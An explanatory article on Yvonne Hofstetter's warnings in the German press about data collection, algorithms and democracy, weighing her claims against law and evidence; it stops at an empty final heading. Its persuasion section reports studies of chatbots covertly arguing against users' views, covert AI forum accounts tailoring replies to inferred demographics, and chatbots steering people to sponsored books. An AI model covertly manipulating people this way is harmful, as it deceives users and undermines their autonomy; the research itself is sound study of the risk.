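# Yvonne Hofstetter's warnings about algorithms and democracy in the German press

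## Who Yvonne Hofstetter is and where she made her case

Yvonne Hofstetter (born 1966) is a German lawyer, essayist and software executive. From 2013 on she argued in newspapers, books and public talks that the mass collection of personal data, together with software that learns from it, threatens human dignity and democracy. At the time she ran a company that builds such software, and much of the attention she received had to do with that. She wrote for lay readers and spoke to lay audiences, including members of the Bavarian state parliament.

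### Career and books

Hofstetter studied law and then moved into information technology, though her biographies differ slightly on the date. The speaker's note in her *Die Macht der Algorithmen* (2015), the printed text of a lecture she gave in the Bavarian parliament on 11 November 2014, dates her career in the industry from 1999. Deutsche Telekom's *Yvonne Hofstetter, lawyer and an essayist* dates her work with learning machines from 1998. Forum Alpbach, an Austrian conference, gives the fullest list of her posts in *Yvonne Hofstetter*: a customer-relations job at iXEC Executive Management Systems from 1999, product management at the American software company EXE Technologies from 2001, a year at the German branch of Altrilog, and a senior post at VH Finance Technologies from 2005 to 2009.

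By then she was working in algorithmic currency trading, in which a program gathers market prices, computes which mix of currencies would serve the investor best and places the orders itself, while the human trader stays on to monitor it. Her first known newspaper essay, *Ein totalitäres System* ("A Totalitarian System") (Hofstetter, 2013), described a program that might buy 2.67 million pounds sterling and repeat the calculation a minute later, around the clock, five days a week.

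In 2009 she became managing director of Teramark Technologies, a small firm near Munich. GESDA's *Yvonne Hofstetter* (2024), a profile from a Geneva science foundation, credits her with founding it, as does the 2014 programme of re:publica, a large Berlin conference on digital society. The author note to her 2013 essay and the booklet of her parliamentary lecture mention only that she ran it. Teramark's products included software for judging risk in financial markets. They also included systems for planning deliveries in cities, according to the author note to Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* (2017). Its customers were companies and public bodies.

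She wrote three books in this period. *Sie wissen alles* ("They Know Everything", 2014) is about intelligent machines entering everyday life and, in the words of its subtitle, why we must fight for our freedom. *Das Ende der Demokratie* ("The End of Democracy", 2016) extends the warning to politics, predicting that artificial intelligence will take it over and leave citizens as wards. *Der unsichtbare Krieg* ("The Invisible War", November 2019) turned, as the title suggests, to conflict between states, the field of her later defence work. The first two became bestsellers, according to GESDA. Hofstetter also sat on Deutsche Telekom's data protection advisory board and received the Theodor Heuss Award in 2018 for her part in the debate about unregulated AI.

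### Algorithm, Big Data, machine learning

Hofstetter began her lecture in the Bavarian parliament by apologising to the mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists in the room. She said that her brief was to speak understandably, and that she might generalise so much that it would make their hair curl. She therefore knows that her definitions are loose.

Hofstetter said that an algorithm is a calculation procedure. This agrees with the textbook definition, a finite list of unambiguous steps that turns an input into an output, which includes long division and sorting an address list. She usually uses the word more narrowly, for a program that takes data about people or markets and computes a forecast or a decision. Ursula Münch, the political scientist who introduced her that evening, also used it narrowly, for a mathematical model that draws on existing data to produce a prediction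 with some probability attached. The claim that algorithms rule our lives makes sense only in this narrower sense of the word.

"Big Data" commonly refers to data sets too large, too varied or too quickly changing for ordinary databases. Hofstetter thought marketing managers had invented the phrase. She used it for the whole business of collecting, processing, storing and reselling data, including the software that draws conclusions from it. She didn't consider that software new, because the technique came from the military. So when she objects to Big Data, she may be objecting to the collection, the trade or the conclusions, and a law that deals with one of these need not affect the others. A ban on reselling customer records, for instance, would still let a company draw any conclusions it liked from its own records.

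In machine learning, a program develops its decision rule through training instead of following one written by a programmer. It starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, produces an answer, compares the answer with a known example or receives a score for it, and shifts the numbers so that the next answer is slightly better. After many rounds the numbers amount to a rule, though often not one that anybody could put into words. Learning from known examples and learning from rewards are both standard methods, and Hofstetter illustrated each. For the parliamentarians, she described the first with a wheelchair from a research project in Lausanne that a disabled person steers by thought. The patient puts on a cap fitted with electrodes and thinks "left" repeatedly until the software has identified the matching pattern of brain activity, then does the same for "right". In the 2013 essay, she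 illustrated the second by comparing the training of software trading "agents" to that of a pet, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for missing it.

She then told her listeners to think of "optimisers" whenever they heard "machine learning", because the two were the same. They overlap, but they are not identical. Training does optimise something, usually the size of the error, but a trained spam filter just sorts mail and doesn't act to increase any quantity in the world. An old-fashioned route planner optimises by looking for the shortest way, without having learned anything. Hofstetter's description best fits the trading programs she had spent her working life on, which learn and then keep acting on the market to raise a profit. When she writes about advertising, credit or delivery vans, she imagines this sort of program behind them. She is sometimes right, but each case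 has to be checked.

### The Feuilleton under Frank Schirrmacher

The Feuilleton is the culture section of a German newspaper. Alongside reviews of books, plays and exhibitions, it publishes long essays in which scholars, novelists and sometimes politicians argue about history, science and the state of the country. Replies often appear in rival papers, and a dispute can last for months. The best-known example is the historians' dispute of 1986 about how the Nazi crimes compare with others, which began with an essay in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ). A debate about technology in the Feuilleton reaches people who would never open a computer magazine, and they encounter it as a debate about how to live.

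The FAZ, a conservative daily, has a board of publishers instead of a single editor-in-chief. Frank Schirrmacher was the publisher responsible for the Feuilleton until his death in June 2014. In *Reclaim Autonomy*, a volume that grew out of a conference in Schirrmacher's memory, Augstein (2017) wrote that Schirrmacher had made the section the place where intellectuals developed their criticism of the digital age. According to Augstein, Schirrmacher believed that digital technology was changing markets, states and minds all at once and that only an equally broad criticism could answer it. So he brought together computer scientists, historians of science and former ministers, who do not normally write for the same pages.

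One of Schirrmacher's own articles illustrates the approach. It concerns the halt in European air traffic after an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010. As Augstein retells the article, the planes were grounded because a British computer simulation showed dangerous ash in the air, which no measurements had yet confirmed. Airlines, pilots and authorities all had to follow the simulation. Schirrmacher cared less about the ash than about the officials, who had no room left for judgement and behaved like algorithms themselves.

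Augstein was writing a tribute, and tributes tend to overstate their subject's influence. Münch was not writing one, but she described the same change in 2014. She said the German Feuilleton began writing about algorithms once people noticed that companies like Google and Facebook used the language of the open web while depending on the covert collection of user data. She added that some researchers and practitioners thought the alarm was exaggerated, a typical case of "German Angst", while others accepted that the data could be abused but expected regulation to deal with it.

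Schirrmacher had written that military and economic life were merging, so that private firms could now produce data with military precision. Hofstetter suited this setting because she made much the same argument from experience. She had colleagues with a background in defence technology and had sold trading software herself. It is not known whether she or Schirrmacher took the idea from the other. Other people wrote about the subject too. In April 2014, for example, the FAZ Feuilleton published Nassehi (2014), *Wer hat die privaten Daten verraten?* ("Who betrayed our private data?"), an essay by the sociologist Armin Nassehi on the danger Big Data poses to privacy and personal autonomy.

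### Snowden, Prism and the unfinished EU reform

In early June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American intelligence agency NSA. One of the first programmes they revealed was Prism, through which the agency obtained emails, files and other data from American internet companies, including Google and Facebook. Commercial data collection and state surveillance had mostly been treated as separate topics until then, but both were drawing on the same data.

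Germans already had a legal vocabulary for it. In 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped a national census and derived from the constitution a right to decide how one's personal data is used. In a July 2014 lecture, the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein discussed Snowden's revelations alongside that ruling and Orwell's *1984*, and saw reason for a critical review thirty years after the ruling and the year in which the novel is set (Datenschutzzentrum, 2014). Chancellor Angela Merkel reacted less confidently. In the summer of 2013 she said that the internet was "Neuland", new territory, for all of us, and was widely mocked.

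Other politicians wrote in the newspapers. Christian Lindner, then deputy leader of the liberal FDP, published a guest essay in the FAZ in August 2013. According to the FDP's summary, *Die digitale Welt braucht einen Ordnungsrahmen* (2013), he complained that the parties were merely blaming each other for the spying and called on the state to civilise the market in data. Heiko Maas, who became justice minister that December, later set out a charter of digital rights in *Die Zeit*. Under one of its articles, no human being may become the object of an algorithm. Hofstetter was making a very similar point about human dignity, so she was hardly alone by the middle of the decade.

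The European Commission proposed a general data protection regulation in January 2012 to replace rules from 1995. The European Parliament backed it in March 2014, but the member states were still negotiating, and the regulation did not take effect until May 2018. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green politician who steered it through the Parliament, blamed the German government for much of the delay. He called his essay in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Digitale Schwellen*, a collection from the Green party's foundation, "Blockade made in Germany". A year after the first reports of the spying affair, the editors of FIfF-Kommunikation (2014), the journal of an association of socially engaged computer scientists, found that it had had few serious political consequences. Hofstetter published her first book and gave her first big talks in this period, when the public was alarmed and the new rules did not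 yet exist.

### Essays, interviews and broadcasts

Hofstetter's earliest known essay appeared in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung (F.A.S.), the FAZ's Sunday edition, and is dated 8 June 2013, two days after the first reports on Prism. In it she warns that software built to maximise advantage is spreading from the stock exchange into the rest of life. The essay was probably not a response to Snowden, despite the timing. She mentions Prism in only one sentence, as a fresh example of the state using such technology too, and the rest of the piece would stand without it. On its website, the FAZ filed the essay under politics rather than the Feuilleton, although Hofstetter is now associated with the Feuilleton debate.

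According to the note in the parliamentary booklet, by the end of 2014 she had set out her ideas prominently and more than once in the FAZ and *Die Zeit*. The note gives no titles or dates, and none have been confirmed for *Die Zeit*. Her traceable signed essays after 2013 appeared elsewhere. "Big Data und die Macht des Marktes" ("Big Data and the Power of the Market") was published on 9 March 2015 in *Big Data* (2015), by Morozov, Stöcker and colleagues, an issue of the Federal Agency for Civic Education's journal. In the Böll foundation's collection, she wrote about the path from analysing data to steering people. In April 2017 a Protestant academy on Lake Starnberg published her guest column, *Digitale Revolution, gesellschaftlicher Umbruch*. In it, Hofstetter (2017) contrasted the East Germans who tore down the Wall with a reunited people now embracing total surveillance in the form of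 iCloud and Google Fit. Her essay on social media and propaganda opened the main part of Augstein's volume the same year.

She was also one of nine signatories of *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur* ("Digital Democracy Instead of Data Dictatorship"), an appeal by Helbing, Frey and colleagues against the automation of society. The other signatories included the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Scientific American published the English version on 25 February 2017, which gave the argument its widest international audience.

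Her talks are better documented than her interviews. In 2014 she spoke in Berlin at re:publica, whose programme listed an introduction to algorithms, including their opportunities and risks. That November she appeared at an evening event in the Bavarian parliament with Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former justice minister who had resigned in protest against the bugging of private homes.

There is little evidence about her interviews and broadcasts. The booklet mentions "numerous interviews" without giving details. On 17 December 2014 Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, released a video profile just under a minute long, DW's *Yvonne Hofstetter* (2014), in which she called for new laws to protect privacy and regulate algorithms. The entry for her social media accounts reads "None". No dated appearance is confirmed for the public radio stations Deutschlandfunk and Bayerischer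 Rundfunk, or for the television talk shows, though she may well have been on all of them. German law long required public broadcasters to remove many programmes from their websites after a set period, and newspapers keep much of their archives behind a paywall, whereas foundations and civic education bodies leave their publications online for free. The list of her known work therefore probably overrepresents lectures and edited volumes.

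## From collecting data to steering people

Hofstetter kept returning to one argument in her essays and talks. She never set it out as a list, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Phones, browsers, cars and household devices collect data about people nearly everywhere.
2. Software merges the data into a picture of each person.
3. Software then computes what to do about that person, and sometimes does it.
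4. People therefore become steerable as well as predictable.

The last line comes from Hofstetter's 2013 essay in the F.A.S., where she wrote that we had become not only "berechenbar" (calculable) but "steuerbar" (steerable). It doesn't follow from the other three lines, because a program may compute the ideal measure for someone and the person may still ignore it. The argument must also assume that the measure works, which it could do in two very different ways. A company can change what a person is able to do, by refusing a loan, raising a premium or dictating a route, or it can change what the person wants, through advertising, recommendations or conversation. Hofstetter calls both steering, though the evidence for them differs.

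### The surveillance aircraft

Hofstetter's standard illustration is the AWACS, a military plane that uses a large radar to watch the airspace around it. In her 2014 lecture to the Bavarian parliament, she divided its work into three steps and told her listeners to remember them for the digital future.

The plane first collects data. Near Ukraine, for example, its radar sends out beams and detects their reflections from other aircraft, while a passive sensor only receives signals. The crew also has reports from intelligence officers and civilian flight plans, which Hofstetter said were on paper. These sources do not naturally fit together, since a radar echo is a signal and a flight plan is a list of times and places.

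The next step, situation analysis, merges all the data into a live picture of who is in the air. In her 2017 column, Hofstetter listed speed, the size of the radar reflection and flight plans as the raw data for telling civilian aircraft from military ones, but she did not explain how they are merged. One standard method is to update the odds with each clue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one aircraft in ten is military, so the odds are 1 to 9. A plane is flying at a speed four times as common among military aircraft as among civilian ones, which makes the odds 4 to 9. It also matches no flight plan, which is ten times as common among military aircraft, so the odds become 40 to 9, or a probability of about 82%. Either clue alone would have given a much lower probability. The calculation is correct only if speed and flight plans are unrelated within each group of aircraft. If the fast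 military planes are also the ones that file no plans, it counts the same evidence twice.

The last step is the control strategy. Once the system has identified a Russian Sukhoi fighter over Latvia, the choice is whether to shoot it down or let it go. Hofstetter said in 2014 that machines are very good at making decisions under uncertainty and that, ideally, a machine would make this one. In the 2017 column she wrote that the machine's control strategy would make such a decision itself. In reality officers make it, and she mentioned the operators on board only in passing. The AWACS therefore illustrates collecting and merging data well, but is a poor example of a machine that steers.

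Classifying people also differs from classifying aircraft. A pilot can fly up and check whether a plane is a Sukhoi, but with people, the companies mostly want a forecast. In an interview that an anonymous blogger translated into English as *AI expert says*, Hofstetter said that the past doesn't matter to them: "It's all about the future." A bank that forecasts a default and refuses the loan never finds out whether the customer would have repaid it, so its picture of that customer may be wrong for years without anyone noticing.

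Hofstetter was inconsistent about how far the shift from collecting data to steering people had gone. In June 2013 she wrote that people had already become steerable. In November 2014 she told the parliamentarians that industry had solved data collection and was working hard on situation analysis for consumers, and that things would become critical with the control strategy. The lecture is more careful than the 2013 text and puts most of the steering in the future.

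### From air defence to the stock exchange to the shop

Hofstetter said that physicists leaving the arms industry brought data fusion, a military technique, into commerce. After the Warsaw Pact collapsed, European governments reorganised their arms industries, and in 2000 several manufacturers merged into EADS, now Airbus. Many of the physicists who had built data fusion systems did not go along with this. They looked for an equally combative industry and found it in the stock exchange, where they went on building the same systems. This first wave of commercialisation, as she called it, included "Big Speed", her term for high-frequency trading, in which programs exploit small differences between the prices of the same share in different places. The second wave concerns consumers. Its data come from people instead of aircraft, and Hofstetter dated the flood of such data to the launch of the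 iPhone.

This may well be accurate about her colleagues' careers, but it leaves out much of the technology's history. American lenders were scoring borrowers statistically in the 1950s, and mathematicians were running computerised investment funds in the 1980s. We also can't infer much about what a method does to civilians from its military origin, since satellite navigation was a military system too.

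She had better evidence from her own work. About fifteen years before the lecture, her team built a system for the Bavarian criminal police that merged data from many police stations. The police suspected that the drug trade was moving from one city to another, but the software indicated that it was moving from one ethnic group to another. The police then had to decide whether the law required them to delete inferences based on a conviction once the conviction expired. For example, the system might have inferred that a man was behind a deal partly because he had once shared a prison with another suspect. They decided that they did have to delete such inferences, and the deletion system ended up larger and more expensive than the analysis. Hofstetter said that investment banks now run the same kind of analysis on Facebook data, and that nobody there talks about deleting anything.

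The police case shows that merged data can produce conclusions nobody supplied, and that these conclusions can outlast the facts behind them. But the software didn't steer anyone, because investigators still had to act on the lead it gave them.

### The trader, the lorry driver and the call to withhold data

The 2013 essay, "Ein totalitäres System", begins with people whose work is now done by software. Hofstetter wrote that currency traders may keep their jobs, but only as "Algo-Babysitter". The program they supervise already follows the AWACS sequence of collecting, analysing and deciding, which she explained to the parliamentarians more than a year later.

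The other worker she describes is a lorry driver. To reduce the number of lorries in large French cities, planners wanted to set up logistics centres at the city limits. Each lorry would carry a tablet that reports its position to the nearest metre and runs an agent, a program that represents the lorry. The agents bid to deliver parcels, and an optimiser at the centre picks the most economical offer. The bids depend on the distance to the recipient or warehouse, the cost, the traffic and how full the lorry is. The driver just follows the route the agent has worked out, which in Hofstetter's view makes the driver part of the machine.

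Dispatchers told drivers where to go long before there were agents, so the driver probably loses less freedom than she implies. But the instructions can now change by the minute, and there may be nobody to argue with. She mentions fewer lorries as the scheme's purpose without weighing it as a benefit. Still, this is the clearest case of steering in the essay, because an employer can require drivers to follow the route.

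Hofstetter thinks trading software is as critical to a stock exchange as air traffic control is to flying, but the financial industry rarely treats it with the same care. Testing is slow and expensive, and the market effect a program was meant to exploit may be gone before the tests are finished. Many fund managers don't understand their programs, so they can't tell when one is reaching its limits. They look at past trading results, but average annual profit is a poor measure of a program's quality. Some programs also send out false information to draw out other traders, a practice she says military researchers call "intentional lying of counterparties".

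Hofstetter advises readers to withhold their data and to resist every collection of it and every trade in it, including by residents' registration offices and tax authorities. This is odd advice from a lawyer, since Germans must by law register their address and declare their income. In the same essay she points out that people who give away no data are shut out, and that someone without a Facebook profile has worse chances of finding work. She seems to have seen that following her advice alone puts a person at a disadvantage, because she goes on to suggest research into whether cooperative action, such as voluntary restraint by many people, could wear the system down. In the translated interview she was more pessimistic. Asked whether it helps to leave as few traces as possible, she replied "Relatively little", though she still recommended it.

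### What "totalitarian" means in the essay

Hofstetter calls the system totalitarian because it reaches into all our social relationships. Political scientists usually reserve the word for systems that also have a ruling party or leader, an official ideology, terror, and control of the press and the economy. None of these appear in the essay. The system she describes has no ruler or centre, and she stresses that this is why nobody can shut it down. It punishes people by excluding them, and its only goal is private advantage.

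One could reply that a system can be total without a dictator. If employers, insurers, shops and friends all judge people by the same standard, and people can't escape it, they may feel much the same pressure to conform. Hofstetter has something like this in mind when she writes of having to be always the fastest, the best and the most beautiful. But this would make the system oppressive and hard to leave, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title. The essay also gives little evidence that one standard governs friendship or family life. It mentions social networks and social shopping, where companies merge consumer data with personal data to earn more from advertising. For German readers, the word "total" also recalls the Nazi and East German dictatorships, and that association adds to the argument's force.

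### Better decisions and unnoticed failures

The essay calls optimisers "better than us", yet claims that the people who use them can't tell when they fail. These claims appear to contradict each other, but both can be true if a program does well on ordinary days and very badly on rare ones. Suppose a program has a 1% chance each day of losing €150 and otherwise earns €1. On average it loses 51 cents a day, but it has about a 55% chance (0.99^60) of getting through a 60-day trial without a single loss.

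This supports Hofstetter's complaint about superficial testing. It also undermines her claim that the machines decide better, because the obvious evidence for that is past profits, and she has just explained why they prove so little. She offers no other measurement. In the lecture, Hofstetter said that traders who had once worked with artificial intelligence never wanted to trade without it again, even if they knew the market very well. That is evidence of dependence, which she herself found frightening, but not evidence that the programs are good.

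### From markets to everyday life

Hofstetter extends her argument from the stock exchange to the rest of life by analogy. In 2013 she did so cautiously, calling it "gut vorstellbar" (easy to imagine) that similar mechanisms would spread. By 2014 she was calling the financial markets a blueprint. She drew on them to warn that things can go badly wrong, that whoever has the better algorithms has the advantage, and that the technology keeps spreading even when everyone knows it causes failures, because the exchanges earn money from it.

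The danger of a sudden crash transfers least well from trading to everyday decisions. On an exchange, all the programs react to the same prices. When one sells, the price falls, other programs register the fall and sell too, and the loss can spread before anyone notices. Credit decisions and book recommendations have no shared price to link them so tightly, so one mistake doesn't cause another within a millisecond. But everyone can see a market crash afterwards, and prices often recover, whereas a wrongly refused loan doesn't show up on any chart. Everyday errors are therefore less likely to cascade and more likely to go unnoticed, so they fit Hofstetter's worry about hidden failures better than her example of the crash does.

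Her point about money carries over most easily. A company that profits from a flawed system has little reason to stop using it, whether it runs an exchange or sells advertising. This explains why such systems spread, but it isn't evidence that they influence the people they target.

### The flash crashes, the dossiers and the insurance surcharge

Some of the facts Hofstetter gave the parliamentarians are more solid than others. She said an American team had found 18,500 flash crashes since 2006, too fast for the human eye. She was probably referring to a 2013 study by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, which counted sudden jumps upwards as well as crashes. In the same passage, she said that the first flash crash happened in 2010. She was using the term both for the plunge of the whole American stock market within minutes in May 2010 and for thousands of movements in single shares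 that lasted a second or so. These brief movements suggest that machines trade in ways no human can follow, but not that there were 18,500 disasters.

She also said that the data broker Acxiom had compiled dossiers on 700 million citizens. Since the United States had only about 320 million inhabitants, that must be a worldwide figure. In the translated interview she added that each profile has over 3,000 characteristics, and concluded that almost everyone who has ever been online probably has one. But about three billion people were using the internet by then, so 700 million profiles would cover only about a quarter of them. The figure also doesn't measure how accurate or complete a typical profile is.

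Hofstetter's claims about credit became firmer during a single lecture. She first said that people who often press the delete key in online forms "perhaps" have less education and will then probably find it hard to get a loan. Some minutes later, she said that keystrokes determine whether you get a loan or health insurance. Her source for the general idea was a former Google employee who had founded ZestFinance, a credit-scoring company, and who regarded all data as credit data. He had a product to sell, so his view is better evidence of what the industry hoped to do than of what banks did. She also said that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the American central bank, had failed to refinance his house because he had left his job and now lived from books and lectures, but a bank clerk reviewing a paper form might have objected for the same reason.

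The insurance example changed most. In 2014 Hofstetter told it as a story about a colleague with a military background who moved to the United States for a new job. The health insurer asked for his Facebook profile and, when he had none, charged him 15% more. In the 2017 column she stated as a general fact that anyone in the United States without a Facebook profile or something similar pays 15% more for health insurance. The column has notes for several other claims but none for this one.

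The claim is wrong as a general statement. Since January 2014, under the Affordable Care Act, insurers selling ordinary policies to individuals and small firms may vary the premium only by age, place of residence, family size and tobacco use, so a surcharge for a missing profile would be illegal. The colleague may still have paid one, for instance if he bought his policy before 2014 or took out short-term cover, which those rules exempt. The story illustrates a real risk, that companies treat a missing profile as suspicious, and it is relevant to the right to stay offline that Hofstetter later demanded. But it is one man's experience, and American law already banned such surcharges for most policies when she told it.

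### Experiments on persuasion

When Hofstetter wrote her early essays, it was hard to test whether software could change what people want. Chatbots have made this easier, because researchers can now run thousands of conversations under controlled conditions.

The largest comparison of AI with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the tests of opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them. These chats typically took 14 minutes in the first experiment. A control group chatted about something non-political. In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions about 14 points more than the control chat did. It beat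 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and, in a later experiment, professional canvassers by 5.9. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers by about 7.

That is strong evidence that software can change minds and even behaviour. But the AI's advantage apparently came from the length and speed of its replies, not from knowledge of its audience. The researchers had instructed it to persuade by providing information, and it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.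 So a persuader may not need personal data. This weakens the link Hofstetter draws between collecting data and steering people, but it is hardly reassuring, because a law against collecting data would not prevent this sort of persuasion. The effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later.

These participants had agreed to sit through an argument, whereas Hofstetter feared a device that people use every day and that nudges them without their knowledge. The closest test of this is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other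 two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions spread) and the open conversation by 0.36, which correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

A one-point shift across all voters could still decide a close election. The experiment also covered only one policy, and users who seldom mentioned it would have seen few of the chatbot's arguments. Even so, the result counts against the idea that constant, hidden influence is especially powerful, since here it was far weaker than open argument. The chatbot used only each person's prior opinion, not the kind of profile Hofstetter described.

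Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested the value of such profiles more directly by comparing AI messages tailored to the recipient with a single generic message and with interactive conversations. All three changed attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that tailoring made messages much more persuasive. If this holds up, knowing a lot about a person adds little to a good argument, at least in politics, though a richer profile or a longer campaign might have more effect.

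This kind of tailoring has already happened. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed comments from an experiment in which 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on an online forum over four months. The accounts inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from old posts and adapted their replies accordingly. This is nearly Hofstetter's sequence of collecting, analysing and acting, applied to people who had not agreed to it. But Jaidka and Ahmed studied the tactics in the comments and did not measure whether the comments changed anyone's mind.

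Hofstetter worried about shopping at least as much as about politics, and the results on shopping look less comforting. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book with either a search engine or a chatbot. Without telling participants, the researchers had marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. They found that persuasion by the chatbots nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books. People probably feel less strongly about which book to take than about economic policy, so a hint influences them more. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so this too is evidence for the power of whoever runs the chatbot more than for that of a profile.

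*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of these effects outside the laboratory, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use the technology. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is not completely reassuring. But it doesn't fit well with Hofstetter's 2013 statement that people had already become steerable.

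The lorry driver's case is different, because the route comes with the job and no one has to change the driver's mind. The same is true of a borrower whose bank has accepted a low score. In such cases software can steer people even if it is bad at persuading them, as long as someone with power over them acts on its results.

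## Platform power, human dignity and democracy

Hofstetter argues that when software can classify and steer people, whoever owns both the personal data and the learning machines gains power, and that this power is moving from states to a few American companies. She says these companies violate human dignity by treating people as raw material. She also argues that people without privacy begin to conform, while democracy depends on people who think and live differently. Someone could accept her claims about power and still reject those about dignity and conformity.

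### Who holds the data and the machines

Hofstetter told the Bavarian parliamentarians in 2014 that power comes from having both data and the technology to interpret them, and that Google had both. She listed its recent purchases: makers of military robots and drones, the satellite company Skybox, and three British firms working on learning machines, two of them with German co-founders. She said a layperson can't see what a drone has to do with a heating sensor, but that after seventeen years in the business she knew what one could build from such parts.

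Hofstetter was half right. In 2017 Google sold Skybox and the robot maker Boston Dynamics and gave up its high-altitude drones, so it never built the surveillance machine she pictured. But it kept DeepMind, one of the three British firms, and DeepMind now develops Google's main AI models.

Hofstetter argues that power is leaving the state, citing the fact that even the NSA had to get its data from Google and Facebook. The companies had collected more data than the state, but the state could make them hand it over, so the example doesn't show that the state is weak. The companies have probably gained a new kind of power without taking much existing power from governments.

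The political scientist Andreas Jungherr supports a version of her claim, although he is sceptical of most warnings about AI and democracy. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie*, Jungherr (2023) argues that AI increases the power of technology companies over both the public and states. The theoretical breakthroughs began at universities, but companies lead in developing and applying them. Public institutions may eventually lose the ability to build such systems or examine them critically, and would then be unable to supervise them well.

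Justus Haucap, an economist on the commission that advises the German government on monopolies, thought the fear of Google was exaggerated. In the discussion after the lecture, Münch quoted him as saying that there was too much "Google-Bashing" and that the company was at most a "Monopölchen", a tiny monopoly. The usual argument for this view is that users can switch to another search engine in seconds for free. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger replied that Google had up to 90% of the market and that many online businesses depended on it for their existence. Such businesses can't leave Google as easily as users can, because they need to be found where their customers search. Haucap's description has looked less plausible since August 2024, when an American federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

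Hofstetter said the problem was the technologies Google was accumulating, not its search engine. Competition law wouldn't necessarily help with that, because she would still object to ten rival companies that each tracked everybody, even though they might satisfy a competition authority.

### People as raw material

Article 1 of the German constitution declares human dignity inviolable. In her 2017 column, Hofstetter explained this by drawing on Immanuel Kant. In this view, human beings are subjects with rights and duties because they are capable of responsibility, conscience and morality, while the rest of creation consists of objects. The data industry calls personal data the raw material of the 21st century. To Hofstetter, this means the industry sees people as deposits to exploit and its users as goods instead of customers.

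Kant's rule is narrower than Hofstetter's summary of it, because he forbade treating people *merely* as a means. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting home, but the driver has agreed to the job, receives a wage and can quit. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has likewise held that the state may not degrade a person to a mere object, but it has said that such formulas can only indicate the direction in which violations of human dignity may be found.

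Collecting data for advertising doesn't automatically violate human dignity. If people know about it and can refuse without a penalty, it looks like an ordinary exchange. If they don't know, or would lose a loan or a job by refusing, the charge that it violates their dignity is much stronger. Hofstetter's best cases are of this second kind, so her argument depends more on whether people can refuse than on the phrase "raw material".

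### European dignity and American pragmatism

Hofstetter attributes the companies' behaviour to their American origins. She told the parliamentarians that the American constitution starts from freedom, while the European idea of a constitution starts from dignity. She added that American business follows pragmatism, which she described as the philosophy that anything financially successful is good and justified, and she linked this to Calvinism.

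Hofstetter also described the contrast in engineering terms, saying that the American system maximises one variable, profit, whereas the social market economy seeks "something like a Pareto optimum". This is a solution to a problem with several goals in which no goal can be improved without harming another. For instance, a delivery company might be able to cut its costs only by making its drivers work longer. But a problem usually has many such optima, and some strongly favour one goal over the others. The cheapest delivery schedule can be a Pareto optimum even if it exhausts the drivers. The comparison therefore captures the idea that Europe pursues several goals at once, but not that it balances them fairly.

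Hofstetter's account is unfair to the pragmatists. Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey held that we understand an idea by working out its practical consequences, and profit has no special place among these. In a 1906 letter, James complained about his country's worship of the "bitch-goddess SUCCESS" and the "squalid cash interpretation" of the word. Hofstetter is describing an attitude common among businesspeople, and the philosophers aren't to blame for it.

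The legal contrast between the United States and Europe is better, but too simple. When Hofstetter wrote, Congress had passed no general privacy law, while Europe had regulated data for decades. Yet the classic defence of privacy is American. In 1890 the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a right "to be let alone". Hofstetter defines negative freedom in almost exactly the same way.

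Hofstetter portrays Europe too favorably. German companies can monitor their customers without adopting an American philosophy, and she notes in her own column that Merkel hoped Big Data would move the country forward if the doubters fell silent.

### Does lost privacy produce conformity?

In the lecture, Hofstetter said that people show the public a controlled version of themselves and then withdraw into private life, where they can behave differently and try things out. Society gets its variety from these experiments. If someone is always watching, people stop experimenting, and the variety disappears.

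The mechanism is plausible, and there is some evidence for it. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the Snowden revelations. But those readers feared a government, and it is less clear that surveillance by companies for advertising makes people more alike. Hofstetter's example in the column was also about the state. Germany planned a road toll that would identify cars by their number plates, although stickers would have been enough. Since the expected revenue was small, she suspected that the real aims were surveillance and the power to enforce conformity. The European Court of Justice stopped the toll in 2019 because it discriminated against foreign drivers, so her suspicion was never tested.

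The opposite fear, that personalised media would split society into groups that no longer understand each other, was at least as common. Hofstetter endorsed it too, in the appeal she signed with Helbing and others. Both fears could be true if people became more alike within each group while the groups drifted apart, but she didn't develop this idea. Jungherr writes that research has so far not confirmed the fear of filter bubbles, probably because people also use media that no algorithm tailors to them, such as television news.

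### The Digital-Manifest

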